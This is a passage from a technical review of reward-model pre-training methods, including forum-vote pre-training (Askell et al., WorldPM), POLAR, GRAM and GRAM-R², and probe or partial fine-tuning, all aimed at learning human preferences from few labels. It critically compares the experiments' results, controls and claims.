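2. Do the same with the losing answer B. Here the BAD copy should get the higher score.

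One comparison becomes two. If *g*(*T*) is the score of text *T* with GOOD in front minus its score with BAD in front, the loss for the two new comparisons is

$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-g(A)}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{g(B)}\right)$$

Training raises *g*(*A*) and lowers *g*(*B*) without comparing the two scores, so the model in effect learns to classify each answer as good or bad. These labels are crude because an answer counts as good if it beat the other answer in its pair, even when both were poor.

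Averaged over the target sets, binary pre-training beat ranked pre-training by about 5 points with 500 comparisons and by about 2 points with 5,000, although the difference varied a lot from set to set. The result surprised some of the researchers, because ranked pre-training seems closer to the target task, which is also to predict which of two texts should score higher.

Their explanation is that ranked pre-training places every text on a single scale. If the target set orders texts differently, fine-tuning has to undo the old scores before it can learn new ones. Binary pre-training leaves the scores of unlabelled texts less fixed, so fine-tuning has less to undo.

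The format of the target sets may account for part of the advantage. For yes-or-no questions, Askell and colleagues also built comparisons by attaching the right and the wrong label to the same text. Four of the seven target sets are of this kind, so a model pre-trained on GOOD and BAD labels has already practised a very similar task. Ordinary preference comparisons have no such labels, so this practice would not help a model learn from them.

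### A test with made-up symbols

Askell and colleagues tested their explanation on an artificial problem. They put the 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ in a random order and used that order as the target ranking. In a typical comparison, AC repeated several times beat PQ repeated several times. They then made four scrambled versions of the ranking with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, pre-trained a model on each version, and fine-tuned each model on the target ranking.

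The model needed more target comparisons as the ranking became more scrambled. Past a certain amount of scrambling, it did worse than a model with no pre-training. This is good evidence that a conflicting ranking can do harm, so developers have reason to worry about votes that reward something their own labellers dislike.

The evidence for the binary form is weaker. In this test, the researchers made the binary set from the true ranking, labelling symbols in the top half GOOD and those in the bottom half BAD. It helped about as much as a moderately scrambled ranking. But these labels were a coarse, correct summary of what the model would later have to learn, and forum votes may not be correct. A more realistic test would have converted each scrambled ranking into GOOD and BAD labels and checked whether the conversion reduced the damage from scrambling.

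### Preference loss alone can backfire

Two more details of the method affected how well pre-training carried over. The first was a special token at the end of each text, where the model gives its score. Without it, nothing marks the text as finished, and a few more words can reverse a sentence's meaning.

The other was a second loss, which trained the model during pre-training to predict the text of the better item word by word. Askell and colleagues gave this language-modelling loss the same weight as the preference loss. They compared the combination with each loss alone, using Reddit for pre-training and the summaries and HellaSwag as targets. Language modelling alone did about as well as no pre-training. Preference loss alone helped when there were few target comparisons, but with more of them the model did worse than one without pre-training. The combination helped throughout.

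The researchers suspect that a model trained only to predict votes picks up shallow cues, such as text length or how often certain words appear. These cues predict votes fairly well but don't carry over to other tasks. Predicting the text itself may force the model to keep features that depend on meaning.

They also tried replacing each losing Reddit comment with one from a language model. Pre-training on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to the summaries, with mixed results on the Ethics sets. HellaSwag and the summaries both contain machine-written text, which may fully explain these gains.

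### Which forum has the most useful votes?

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, tried the same idea on a larger scale with newer models. They first compared three forums by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open language model, on 800,000 comparisons from each, with no fine-tuning afterwards. The table gives accuracy in per cent. RMB is a benchmark whose labels come mainly from GPT-4, with some human checking.

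| Test | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

The model trained on Stack Exchange votes beat those trained on votes from the other two forums on every test. Though trained only on votes on human-written answers, it predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors better than ArmoRM, the former RewardBench leader, which scored 60.2%. ArmoRM did better on checkable answers, scoring 64.3%. Training on votes from the mathematics site alone worked almost as well as training on votes from the whole network, even for general chat, and Wang and colleagues infer that preferences carry over between subjects. They changed how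 they scored some of the benchmarks, so these figures are not directly comparable with published leaderboards.

The size of the vote gap mattered less than one might expect, and its effect depended on the benchmark. Training on comparisons in which the winner led by only one or two votes gave 79.9% on RewardBench, against about 84 to 86% for larger gaps. On RM-Bench, the narrowest gaps gave 75.2%, against 71.1% for leads of 11 votes or more.

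Some votes may be wrong, so the researchers tried cleaning the data with an existing reward model. They dropped every comparison in which that model gave the losing answer a higher score. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange. They also trained models only on the Stack Exchange comparisons that the filter had rejected. The model trained on those where the filter disagreed most strongly with the votes got 15.8% on RewardBench, far below chance.

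Wang and colleagues kept the rejected votes, concluding that these votes express real preferences opposite to the reward model's predictions. Their experiment doesn't establish that the preferences are real, because selecting votes that contradict a reward model makes every label the opposite of that model's prediction. A network trained on those labels will learn to predict the opposite whether the voters were sincere or careless.

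Votes also depend on timing, since an answer that has been online longer has had more chances to collect them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which has 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit forums, addresses this by counting a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still has the higher score (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, 2026). Neither Askell and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe such a rule, so their models may have learned partly to recognise early answers.

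### Fine-tuning after 15 million votes

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues gathered about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange votes and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on each comparison once. They call the resulting models WorldPM. They then fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions on three datasets and compared them with models that had not first been trained on the votes.

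The smallest dataset, HelpSteer2, has about 7,000 comparisons from trained human annotators. These are some of the results for it, in per cent:

| Test | Source of the labels | 7B without votes | 7B with votes | 72B without votes | 72B with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | Chatbot Arena visitors | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| RMB, helpfulness | Mainly GPT-4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
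| PPE, IFEval (following instructions) | Automatic checks | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| PPE, mathematics | Known answers | 71.0 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | Known answers | 70.7 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | Known answers | 57.7 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 69.3 |
| OffsetBias (polished but wrong answers) | Deliberately flawed answers | 78.9 | 86.6 | 83.1 | 89.8 |

Pre-training on votes helped most with mathematics, code and spotting flawed answers. It raised scores on human preferences by 1.6 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one. PPE has enough votes to keep each score's sampling margin below one point, but that margin doesn't include variation between training runs. The smaller model got worse at judging whether a response followed instructions.

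The percentages that Wang and colleagues print beside these scores are relative gains. For example, they give the rise on OffsetBias from 78.9 to 86.6 as 9.8%, although it is 7.7 percentage points. The gains of more than 5% in their abstract are also relative, but the abstract's gains of 4% to 8% from reinforcement learning with WorldPM are in percentage points. Those gains are from three of Alibaba's five internal tests, and the other two improved by 1.1 and 2.3 points.

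The other two fine-tuning datasets are larger. UltraFeedback supplied about 100,000 comparisons, and a collection named RLHFlow about 800,000. Wang and colleagues describe all three as human preference data, but the labels in UltraFeedback come from an AI. Averaging the changes in their results over all 18 reward-model tests gives these gains in percentage points:

| Fine-tuning set | Comparisons | Average gain, 7B | Average gain, 72B |
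|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The benefit was largest for the smallest dataset, which fits what Askell and colleagues found. The datasets also differ in quality and in who labelled them, so size may not be the only cause.

For predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, the free votes were roughly as useful as 7,000 comparisons from trained annotators. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange comparisons scored 62.8% without any fine-tuning. A model of the same size trained only on the annotators' comparisons, from HelpSteer2, scored 62.1%, or 63.3% with a correction for style. Neither dataset came from Arena visitors, and a test on held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons would probably have favoured the annotators' labels more.

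Fine-tuning also erased some of what the model had learned from the votes. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored around 90% on the chat part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect factual errors. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, both model sizes scored 82.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple features are easy to disrupt.

### Why more votes stopped helping with human preferences

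Wang and colleagues also tracked the loss on 12 test sets as they trained WorldPM on more votes. On the three with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell steadily at every model size. Six had checkable answers. The 72-billion-parameter model kept improving on all six, the 7-billion one improved slightly on some and got worse on others, and the 1.5-billion one failed to generalise on any. The remaining three recorded the preferences of Arena visitors, HelpSteer2's annotators and GPT-4. On those, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

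The researchers suspected style. A judge who likes long, heavily formatted answers will disagree with a reward model whose scores don't depend on length, even if the two agree on everything else. To measure this, they took the gap *D* between the reward model's two scores and added the differences *Z* in four features, which were length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

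They chose α and β to best predict the labels in each test set. If the labels favour longer responses, β accounts for that preference, so the reward model no longer loses accuracy for being neutral about length.

This correction made a large difference on Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, and the difference grew with the size of the model and the number of votes it had been trained on. WorldPM's scores depended less and less on style, while Arena votes and GPT-4's labels still favoured it. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model also did better than the 7-billion one on the human labels, but still slightly worse on GPT-4's.

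The same shift away from length appears on held-out Stack Exchange votes. Longer answers tend to get more votes, but early in training the model favored them even more than the voters did. It picked the winner in 82% of comparisons that the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those that the shorter one had won. With more training, the second figure rose slowly while the first held steady.

Style can't be the full explanation, though. Correcting for it barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, and more votes didn't improve them either. Even with the correction, scores on none of the three preference tests kept improving as training went on. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open but suspect that forum voters' preferences conflict with the test labels in other ways. This is plausible, since people on Stack Exchange mostly want correct solutions to technical problems, while Arena visitors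 may want something else, such as a poem.

Best-of-N sampling showed the same conflict. For each prompt in two benchmarks with AI judges, Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had successive versions of WorldPM pick one. Versions trained on more votes picked shorter responses. On Arena Hard, where the instructions tell the judge to value concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million comparisons. On AlpacaEval, where the instructions don't mention concision, results for the 72-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.6 million. Whether more votes helped therefore depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions, and neither benchmark shows what human readers would have chosen.

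After about 12.6 million comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss suddenly dropped. The researchers call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. The drop happened in one training run. Their fine-tuning tests also show substantial gains from a version trained on only 5 million comparisons.

### Two studies, two different recipes

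Wang and colleagues write that they kept the binary approach of Askell and colleagues, but their description of the data doesn't match it. According to their appendix, any two answers with different net votes form a comparison, and the loss favors a higher score for the answer with more votes. One printed example prefers an answer with 11 votes to one with 8, and neither has GOOD or BAD in front of it. This is the ranked form, which Askell and colleagues found to transfer less well. Perhaps Wang and colleagues use "binary" to mean a comparison between two items.

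WorldPM also describes training on the preference loss alone. Askell and colleagues had found that this typically left a model worse off than no pre-training, yet WorldPM improved most results. Its style analysis suggests a possible reason. The shallow cues that worried Askell and colleagues, especially length, dominated early in WorldPM's training but lost influence as the model got larger and was trained on more votes. With 15 million comparisons and 72 billion parameters, the language-modelling loss may no longer be necessary. A direct test would train one recent model on the same votes with and without that loss.

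The studies also measured different things. Askell and colleagues tested each model on held-out comparisons from its own target set, which is the test that matters to a developer with 500 labels. Wang and colleagues tested on benchmarks whose labels came from other people, from GPT-4 or from known answers, and their smallest target set was 14 times the size of that developer's. The evidence for training first on votes when only 500 human preference labels are available therefore comes mostly from Askell and colleagues' 2021 study, and within it from one dataset of summaries.

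### Later uses and an independent test

Anthropic kept using the method. It first trained all the reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* on the mixture from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models.

*LLUMI* (2026) applies the same order of training, without a reward model, to a language model that writes supportive replies to Reddit posts about mental health. Its developers first trained it with DPO on 4,390 comparisons, in which the preferred replies were popular Reddit comments and the rejected ones were either less popular comments or the model's own attempts. They then trained it with DPO again on human evaluations.

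The closest thing to an independent test of WorldPM comes from *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models. To build a reward model, the researchers fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter models on 82,000 comparisons. One was WorldPM, and the other was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The comparisons included about 10,000 from HelpSteer2, 36,000 from its successor HelpSteer3, and others that language models had generated.

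WorldPM was ahead early in training, but the ordinary model caught up and finished slightly higher on RewardBench, with 95.2% against 94.1%. The gap was widest in the section with deliberately misleading answers, where the ordinary model scored 89.7% and WorldPM 86.4%. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that their own 72-billion-parameter model lost 1.5 points on that section when they fine-tuned it on UltraFeedback.

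The ordinary model may have started with an advantage of its own, because *Nemotron-Cascade* describes WorldPM as a further-trained Qwen2.5-72B and doesn't mention instruction training. The scores are also close, and the researchers warn that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score doesn't always produce the best policy. Still, an early lead followed by a tie is what we would expect if training on votes saves labels mainly when there are few of them. Training on votes first could help a developer who has only 500 comparisons, even though the advantage disappears somewhere before 82,000.

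## What else can a reward model be pre-trained on?

Forum votes are cheap because people cast them for their own reasons. Text from language models is also cheap, and developers can generate as much as they can pay to compute. But this text doesn't record anyone's preferences, so pre-training a reward model on it requires another signal. Researchers have used the identity of the model that wrote the text, the wording of the responses, and an AI's judgment of which response is better.

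### Recognising which model wrote a text

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained reward models to tell whether two texts came from the same language model. They call the method POLAR. For each example they took the opening of a document or, in a small share of cases, an instruction. They then picked two models at random from a pool of 184, which included 78 saved versions of a single model from different points in its training. The first model wrote two continuations, *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, and the second wrote one, *B*. POLAR reads a prompt *p*, a reference response and a candidate response, and its loss is

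$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,A_1,A_2)-r(p,A_1,B)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with "written by the same model as the reference" in place of "preferred by a person".

People come in at the fine-tuning stage, where they rank three responses to each prompt. The best response becomes the reference, and training raises the score of the second-best above the score of the worst:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,\text{best},\text{second})-r(p,\text{best},\text{worst})\big)$$

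Dou and colleagues used 150,000 of these rankings, made by company staff with relevant expertise. That is 300 times the size of a 500-comparison target set, and making them would take 5,000 hours at two minutes per ranking.

The pre-training was larger still. The 7-billion-parameter version started from an existing language model and trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took 175 hours on 912 GPUs. Fine-tuning took half an hour on 16 GPUs.

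### Why authorship might be a clue to quality

The argument for POLAR starts from the relation behind DPO. If π\* is the best possible policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x$$

A model could compute the reward from the ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting policy. Dou and colleagues replace this ratio with a judgement of how similar the response is to a reference response. If the reference comes from a policy that behaves as people want, a response that the same policy could have written should get a high score.

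The step from a ratio to a similarity is not rigorous. During pre-training neither model in a pair counts as better, and when a weak model wrote the reference, a strong model's text gets the lower score. All the information about what is good has to come from the reference and the human rankings. Pre-training can only make the network more sensitive to differences between texts, some of which matter to people. For example, some models in the pool got stuck repeating themselves, and the researchers shortened the repetitions but kept them recognisable. Such repetition is a fault as well as a way to identify a model, whereas a favourite turn of phrase is just as identifying but has no effect on quality.

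POLAR performed poorly without the human rankings. The 1.8-billion-parameter version picked the better response in 66.3% of test comparisons after pre-training alone, and in 74.0% after fine-tuning. Choosing the response closest to the reference, as measured by a general-purpose text-similarity model from OpenAI, was correct in 65.5%.

Resemblance to the reference still strongly affects the score after fine-tuning. In one example, the task was to write a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. An exact copy of the reference scored 0.5, a good joke in different words scored −6.9, and a near-copy that falsely added dark wizards to the plot scored −7.7. The ordering is right, but the joke scored much closer to the false summary than to the copy.

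### What POLAR's pre-training added

The main test used RMB, the benchmark also used to test WorldPM. POLAR received the top-ranked response to each question as a reference and had to rank the second-ranked response above the third. Dou and colleagues call this predicting human preferences, although RMB's rankings come from GPT-4. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a small random sample, GPT-4 agreed with people on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Dou and colleagues also added some user queries with responses ranked by people, but did not separate the two sources in their results by task.

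The headline result is for science and technology questions, where the larger POLAR model scored 81.0% and the best conventional reward model scored 54.8%. The reported percentages are consistent with about 84 comparisons in this category, which gives each score a margin of error of 8 to 11 points, so the gap is too wide to be chance. For reasoning, the percentages are consistent with as few as 13 comparisons, which would be too few to rank the models.

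To find out where the gains came from, the researchers skipped the POLAR stage and fine-tuned the same starting models on the same 150,000 rankings. They also trained conventional reward models on those rankings, with no reference. They then used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy and averaged the policy's scores on 20 benchmarks. Before this training, the policy averaged 56.49.

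| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy's average, 1.8B | Policy's average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| No pre-training | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| No pre-training, no reference | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.60 | 59.73 |

Pre-training hardly changed preference accuracy, but giving the model a reference raised accuracy by 9.3 points at the smaller size and 5.7 at the larger. The 7-billion-parameter model did just as well without the new pre-training, so the new pre-training signal can't explain POLAR's average lead of 5.8 points on this test over WorldPM, which is ten times larger.

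The test may not have been able to show much benefit from pre-training. People agree with GPT-4's labels about three-quarters of the time, so a model that had learned its human rankings well might not score much above 76%. Alternatively, 150,000 rankings may teach a model most of what it could have learned from pre-training, as 82,000 comparisons may have done in NVIDIA's test of WorldPM.

The policy results are more favourable. Averaged over several training runs, pre-training added 3.2 points at the smaller size and 2.4 at the larger. The largest gains, 6 to 7 points, came on AI-judged general tasks such as AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. On mathematics and coding the gains were between 0.6 and 1.4 points. Dou and colleagues conclude that preference tests miss qualities that matter in reinforcement learning. The table supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer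 the resulting policy.

POLAR also needs a reference for every prompt the policy trains on. The researchers generated 1.25 million references with strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Training the policy to imitate those references directly left its average at 56.44, so the reward model contributed something beyond the reference text. But a developer who adopts POLAR has to choose which models to imitate, and that choice, along with the human rankings, shapes what the policy learns.

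Dou and colleagues present POLAR's 150,000 examples as a large reduction in labelled data. Their comparison table lists about 40 million labelled samples for Skywork-Reward, a conventional reward model, but their appendix lists 80,000 training comparisons for the same model. If the appendix is right, POLAR used almost twice as many examples as Skywork-Reward. Every ablation also used the full 150,000 rankings, so the experiments don't show how well POLAR would work with 500.

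### Learning to write both responses

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, tested much smaller sets of human labels. GRAM is a generative reward model, which reads a prompt and two responses together and answers "A" or "B". Its training has three stages:

1. The model reads a prompt and learns to write two responses to it, one after the other. Nobody says which is better.
2. It learns to answer "A" or "B" on a large, general collection of labelled comparisons.
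3. It trains on a small set of comparisons from the task the developer cares about.

The loss for the first stage splits into two parts:

$$-\log\pi(y_a,y_b\mid x)=-\log\pi(y_a\mid x)-\log\pi(y_b\mid x,y_a)$$

The second part, predicting one response from another, is less common in ordinary language-model training. It requires the model to represent how two answers to the same prompt can differ, and the researchers argue that learning these differences helps it compare responses later. Removing the second response from the training loss lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 1.9 points, and skipping the whole first stage lowered it by 3.9.

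The full model, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 85.1% on RewardBench, 11 points higher than a conventional reward model trained on the same labels. An ordinary generative model without the extra stage scored 80.0%, so more than half of the gain came from the generative format. The remaining 5 points reflect both the extra stage and label smoothing, which makes the model less certain of each label.

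For the adaptation experiments, Wang and colleagues used Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's human comparisons for harmlessness. They fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 10,000 labels, and GRAM did better throughout than models that had trained only on those labels. Their accuracy figures for summaries were:

| Task labels | Training before them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
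| 3,000 | Both earlier GRAM stages | 75.6% |
| 5,000 | None | 56.5% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unlabelled pairs, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unlabelled pairs, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unlabelled pairs of summaries | 74.7% |
| 92,000 | None | 77.8% |

With 3,000 labels, GRAM came within 2.2 points of a model trained on 92,000, but its second stage had already used a general collection of 400,000 labelled comparisons. That collection includes preferences about summaries, which the researchers had to filter out for the third row of the table. GRAM had therefore probably trained on human judgements of summaries before it was trained on the 3,000 labels.

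The four rows with 5,000 labels are a cleaner test because those models skipped the general labelled stage. Unlabelled pairs from other tasks raised accuracy by 10.9 points, and unlabelled pairs of summaries raised it by 18.2. A developer can do the same at little cost by sampling pairs of responses to the target task's prompts. The method resembles Howard and Ruder's.

However, the control is weak. It scores 56.5% after 5,000 labels, only a little better than chance, and better training settings might have raised that score and reduced the gain. The result also seems to conflict with Askell and colleagues' finding that extra language modelling on Reddit comments did about as well as no pre-training. GRAM's unlabelled text, like its later task, put two responses to one prompt side by side, which may explain the difference. Repeating the 5,000-label test with a stronger control would be more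 useful than another benchmark score.

GRAM also did comparably well when the researchers skipped the second stage and prompted the model to judge responses. It started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and please users, so it could compare responses to some extent beforehand. "No pre-training" in such experiments means no extra stage, and the starting model may already have learned from many human preferences.

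### Labelling its own training data

GRAM's first stage teaches nothing about which response is better. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) added self-training, in which a reward model labels new comparisons and then learns from those labels. The model also writes out its reasons before each verdict.

The researchers first trained a separate model, based on Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, to explain preferences. They trained it on HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,500 comparisons for which people had written their reasons. Given two responses and a label, this model writes an argument for the labelled winner. The researchers used it to add explanations to 1 million labelled comparisons from public datasets, then trained the first version of GRAM-R² on the result.

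Each of three rounds of self-training then worked as follows:

1. GRAM-R² picked the better response in 750,000 unlabelled comparisons built from Stack Exchange.
2. The researchers discarded badly formed outputs and kept the 500,000 verdicts in which the model was most confident.
3. The separate model wrote an explanation for each verdict.
4. GRAM-R² trained again on all the data collected so far.

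The last step was to fine-tune on the human judgements in HelpSteer3.

Errors can grow in this loop. Suppose GRAM-R² wrongly prefers a long answer to a short, correct one. The separate model has learned to justify whatever label it receives, so it writes a plausible case for the long answer. GRAM-R² then trains on both the wrong label and its justification, which makes it more likely to repeat the mistake in the next round.

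The researchers guard against this by taking a majority vote over several runs of the model and discarding uncertain verdicts. Both filters work well on random errors but poorly on a consistent bias. If 20% of the 750,000 verdicts were wrong, there would be 150,000 errors. The second filter drops the 250,000 least confident verdicts, which would remove every error if they were all in that group. But if the errors all came from a consistent bias toward long answers, the filter might remove none of them, and 30% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

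The researchers also generate several explanations for each verdict and keep one that is likely given the comparison but unlikely on its own. This removes stock phrases, but it doesn't check whether the verdict is right, because an argument for the wrong answer can be just as specific.

On RM-Bench, the finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7%, compared with 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same million labels. Much of the difference comes from the explanations, since a version that trained itself only on verdicts scored 80.4%. RM-Bench's labels are not human votes, so the model may still have drifted away from what people prefer despite its high score.

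The adaptation test does use human labels. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 to 4,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons about science and technology, and 2,000 to 8,000 about code, then tested each model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. With 1,000 labels on science and technology, GRAM-R² was 17.1 points more accurate than a generative model trained only on those labels.

The result also depended on human data beyond those 1,000 labels. The model that wrote the explanations had been trained on HelpSteer3 itself, so GRAM-R² had already been exposed to the annotators' views on what makes an answer good through millions of explanations. A developer with 1,000 labels of a new kind, and no written reasons from the same annotators, would probably see a smaller gain. Testing on preferences from an unrelated group of annotators would show how much smaller.

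### Comparisons labelled by another AI

Developers can also have a different AI label the first set of comparisons and save human labels for the second. GRAM-R² comes close to this. An AI judged some of its million public comparisons, such as those in CodeUltraFeedback, and people labelled its final training set. Leaving out all the public comparisons lowered its RM-Bench score from 85.7% to 82.6%, but people had labelled some of them, so the 3.1-point difference doesn't isolate the value of the AI's labels.

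*RLTHF* (2025) also starts from comparisons that a language model has labelled, but it mixes human labels into the same dataset. It repeatedly trains a reward model on the dataset and has people annotate selected comparisons to improve the labels.

In a first stage of this kind, the reward model learns the judge's preferences, which depend on the judge's instructions. The procedure used to build RMB, a test set, illustrates this. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of helpfulness and harmlessness from papers by OpenAI and Anthropic. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote five features that a good response should have, then rated every response on a five-point scale. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn GPT-4's interpretation of the two companies' descriptions.

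GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another, but using a single model to label everything repeats its biases throughout the dataset. At a 75% agreement rate, 400,000 AI labels would include 100,000 that differ from a person's choice.

Whether 500 human labels can correct this depends on the kind of disagreement. They can correct one broad bias, such as favouring long answers, but not many unrelated misjudgements. Askell and colleagues' experiment with made-up symbols suggests that AI labels are most promising when the AI judge mostly agrees with people. They are riskier when the human labels were collected because the AI's judgement was wrong, as it may be for a specialist field or a minority taste.

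The table compares these signals with forum votes. The gains come from different tests and controls, so a larger gain doesn't mean a better method.

| Pre-training signal | Human data afterwards | Gain over the control without pre-training | Were the test labels human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer got more forum votes (WorldPM) | 7,000 comparisons | 2.6 points (7B) and 3.3 points (72B), averaged over 18 tests | Some |
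| Which model wrote the text (POLAR) | 150,000 rankings of three responses | Preference accuracy: 1.4 points (1.8B) and −0.2 points (7B) | Mostly GPT-4's |
| | | Policy's benchmark average: 3.2 points (1.8B) and 2.4 points (7B) | No: known answers and AI judges |
| The wording of two unlabelled responses (GRAM) | 5,000 comparisons | 10.9 to 18.2 points | Yes |
| Public labels, then the model's own labels, with explanations (GRAM-R²) | 1,000 comparisons, plus 40,500 used to train the model that writes explanations | 17.1 points | Yes |
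| Public comparisons labelled partly by AI (within GRAM-R²) | 40,500 comparisons | 3.1 points, against a version that skipped only this stage | No: labelled by how each response was made |

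## Which parts of the model should a small set of labels change?

A developer with 500 human comparisons has to decide how much of the pre-trained network to update with them. The table gives the main options for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 features per token. The attention matrices in the third row are the weights the model uses to combine information from different tokens.

| What training changes | Trainable numbers | Numbers per comparison |
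|---|---|---|
| A linear probe on one layer's activations | 4,096 | 8 |
| A new score layer on top, with the rest frozen | 4,096 | 8 |
| LoRA of rank 16 on the attention matrices | 13.6 million | 27,000 |
| All weights | 8 billion | 16 million |

Even 4,096 weights can fit 500 labels perfectly, so every option can overfit, and these counts aren't enough to choose between them. The options differ more in how they underfit. A probe can only combine features that the network already computes, so if no combination predicts what people prefer, more labels won't help. LoRA and full fine-tuning can build new features, but they can also damage useful existing ones.

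### Reading a frozen network

A probe and a new score layer are the same size and differ only in which layer they read. A score layer normally reads the last layer, which language-model training has shaped to predict the next token. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) found that probes predict preferences best from the middle-to-late layers. In a small Qwen model with 28 layers, accuracy peaked around layer 15 and then levelled off or fell slightly. A developer who freezes the network should therefore try reading from several layers.

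There is some evidence that probes make better use of few labels than fine-tuning does. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two texts was better. They made two copies of the prompt, one ending with "Choice 1" and the other with "Choice 2", and trained a probe on the difference between the model's activations for the two copies. The subtraction removes whatever the copies share and leaves mostly the model's judgement of the answer. With 5,000 labelled examples, the probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, in tests of text quality and common sense.

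The fine-tuned models in this comparison wrote their verdicts as text and had no score layer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of trainable weights. Maiya and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to outperform probes once there are enough labels.

The penalty on a probe's weights matters as well. The squared error in a probe's score gaps normally scales with *d*/*n*, the ratio of features to comparisons. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that if only *k* of the features matter, the best achievable rate is

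$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}$$

For 20 relevant features out of 4,096 and 500 comparisons, this is 0.21, against 8.2 for *d*/*n*. A developer who knew in advance which 20 to use would get 0.04, so having to find them costs a factor of about five. (All three figures leave out constants.)

Searching every set of 20 features is impractical, but an L1 penalty comes close to the same rate under some conditions on the data. It adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues report that an L1 penalty also improved reward models, but the gain depends on only a few features being relevant. A network may spread a single preference, such as a taste for short answers, over hundreds of its 4,096 numbers, which leaves the penalty few weights to remove.

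### Changing the layers beneath

Freezing only the lower layers is a compromise between a probe and full fine-tuning. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) applies this method to the 150-million- and 400-million-parameter versions of ModernBERT, a model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. Each version reads a pair of responses and fills in a blank with the number of the better one. Pan used an automated search to choose the learning rate, the number of frozen layers, and whether to use DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the direction of the weights separately from their size.

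| Task | Frozen layers, 400M model (28 in all) | Frozen layers, 150M model (22 in all) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 26 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 17 |
| Safety | 7 | 12 |

For chat, the search froze almost all the layers in the larger model and almost none in the smaller one. Either the best number of frozen layers depends heavily on the model, or it matters so little that the search picked it more or less at random. DoRA is more promising, since the search chose it for reasoning at both sizes. The larger reasoning model scored 91.2% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, about the same as a 70-billion-parameter reward model, although it had the advantage of being given both responses together.

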